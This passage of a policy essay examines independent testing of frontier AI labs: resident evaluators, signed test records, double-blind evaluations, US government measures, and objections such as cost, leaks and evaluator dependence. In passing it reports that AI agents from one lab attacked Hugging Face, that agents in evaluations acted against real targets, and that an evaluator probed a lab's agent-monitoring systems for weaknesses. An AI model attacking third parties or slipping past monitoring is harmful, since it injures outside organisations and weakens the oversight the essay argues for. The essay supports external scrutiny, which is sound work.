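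The other proposal, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), would place evaluators inside the laboratories permanently. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The evaluators would have access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work, and would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The laboratory could remove sensitive information from the report but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The laboratory would also have to give them a specific reason for refusing any request for information.

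METR tried this first at Anthropic in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI was another early example, but its investigators could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

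Charnock and colleagues focus on how laboratories monitor and restrict their own agents, but resident evaluators could also help check hacking and coding scores. They could confirm which checkpoint produced a score, how many runs the laboratory discarded and whether the model had practised on similar tasks. An outsider cannot learn any of this by testing the finished model.

### Signed records and sealed tests

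Software could do some of this checking without a resident evaluator. After a test, the tester's computer could produce and digitally sign a record of the results, the settings and a hash of the model's weights. Anyone could later verify who signed the record and that nobody had altered it. But a signature does not show that the test was any good, or that the laboratory sells the same model it submitted. To prove that the models match, the computers that serve customers would have to report reliably which model they are running.

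Such methods are still immature. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen have some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari found that this readiness assumes the company cooperates and users have low or medium ability. A company that wanted to cheat could lie about which model it was running or interfere with the reporting system. Signed records therefore protect against mistakes and later alterations much better than against deliberate fraud.

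*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a related method that Google DeepMind tested in August 2026. The model answered the test questions inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model's weights. Neither side had to hand over something valuable, which removes a common reason for refusing secret tests. But the pilot used a Gemini Flash Lite model, not Google's strongest, and the environment ran on Google's own cloud. A simulated company network with live defenders would be much harder to seal this way.

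### What governments have asked for

An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave US federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

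The arrangement is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Classified tests are hard to train for and can include methods too dangerous to publish. The order provides for sharing the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but not for publishing them. The process may therefore inform the government well without helping customers or the public judge a laboratory's announcement.

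The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, adds outside auditors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

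On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. They have until January 31, 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors may therefore start work before those standards exist. They will assess whether the controls work, so hiring them will not by itself confirm any claim about what a model can do.

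Other governments have firmer requirements for outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks.

### Objections to outside testing

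One practical objection is that good tests are expensive, mostly because of the labor involved. Sixty attempts on the Zero Energy network would cost about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, but AISI spent five months building the network. Evaluators could share such networks and reuse them for each new model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that laboratories pay into a common fund, so that no company directly pays its own examiner. Brundage has raised a similar idea, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The industry as a whole would still be paying, so the fund would need managers whom the laboratories could not replace.

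Laboratories also worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists precautions such as code names for unreleased models and separate access for each project. These precautions did not prevent two security incidents that year. METR (2026) reports that thieves stole one of its access keys in March and used it for three weeks, partly because staff were accustomed to heavy use. The key worked only with public models.

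In May, a bug in a public METR website made some sensitive model outputs accessible in principle while attackers were probing METR's systems. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained any of these outputs, and it has since hired a head of security. The incidents are a good reason for evaluators to strengthen their security and for laboratories to let them work on site without taking copies away. They are a weaker reason to oppose outside testing, since laboratories have also had serious security failures.

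The speed of releases is harder to deal with. Testers can run many attempts at once, but 60 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy would process more than four billion tokens, far more than people could read. Testers would need other models to select the passages that matter, and those models make mistakes. Resident evaluators could save time by starting work before a model is finished. A laboratory that can't wait for a proper test of its coding claim can release the model without making the claim. But releasing a model before testing it for dangerous hacking ability defeats the purpose of the test.

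Publishing a hacking test can help attackers and spoil the test for future models. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous details and data. But secrecy can hide faulty tasks, like those auditors found in public coding benchmarks. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could check the tasks before anyone relies on the scores.

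The tests can also be dangerous. After agents in outside evaluations acted against real targets, OpenAI said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access and for reduced safeguards. Better isolation is a sensible response to those accidents, but if laboratories refuse to remove safeguards, outside testers can no longer measure how dangerous a model is.

The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Early access matters more than free tokens, and a laboratory can refuse it next time. METR's confidentiality policy tells staff to base their comments about laboratories on public information and to avoid sweeping judgements about them outside official communications. This protects secrets, but it also limits what some of the best-informed outsiders can say. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, points out in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*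 that evaluators also compete with laboratories for staff. An evaluator's employees may therefore be judging a future employer.

METR has nevertheless published findings that embarrassed the companies it works with, including that Anthropic's public report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. That is good evidence of METR's independence so far, but it doesn't guarantee that a laboratory will cooperate when it has more to hide. After OpenAI limited the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the company to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. Neither the June order nor the September accord creates such a regulator.
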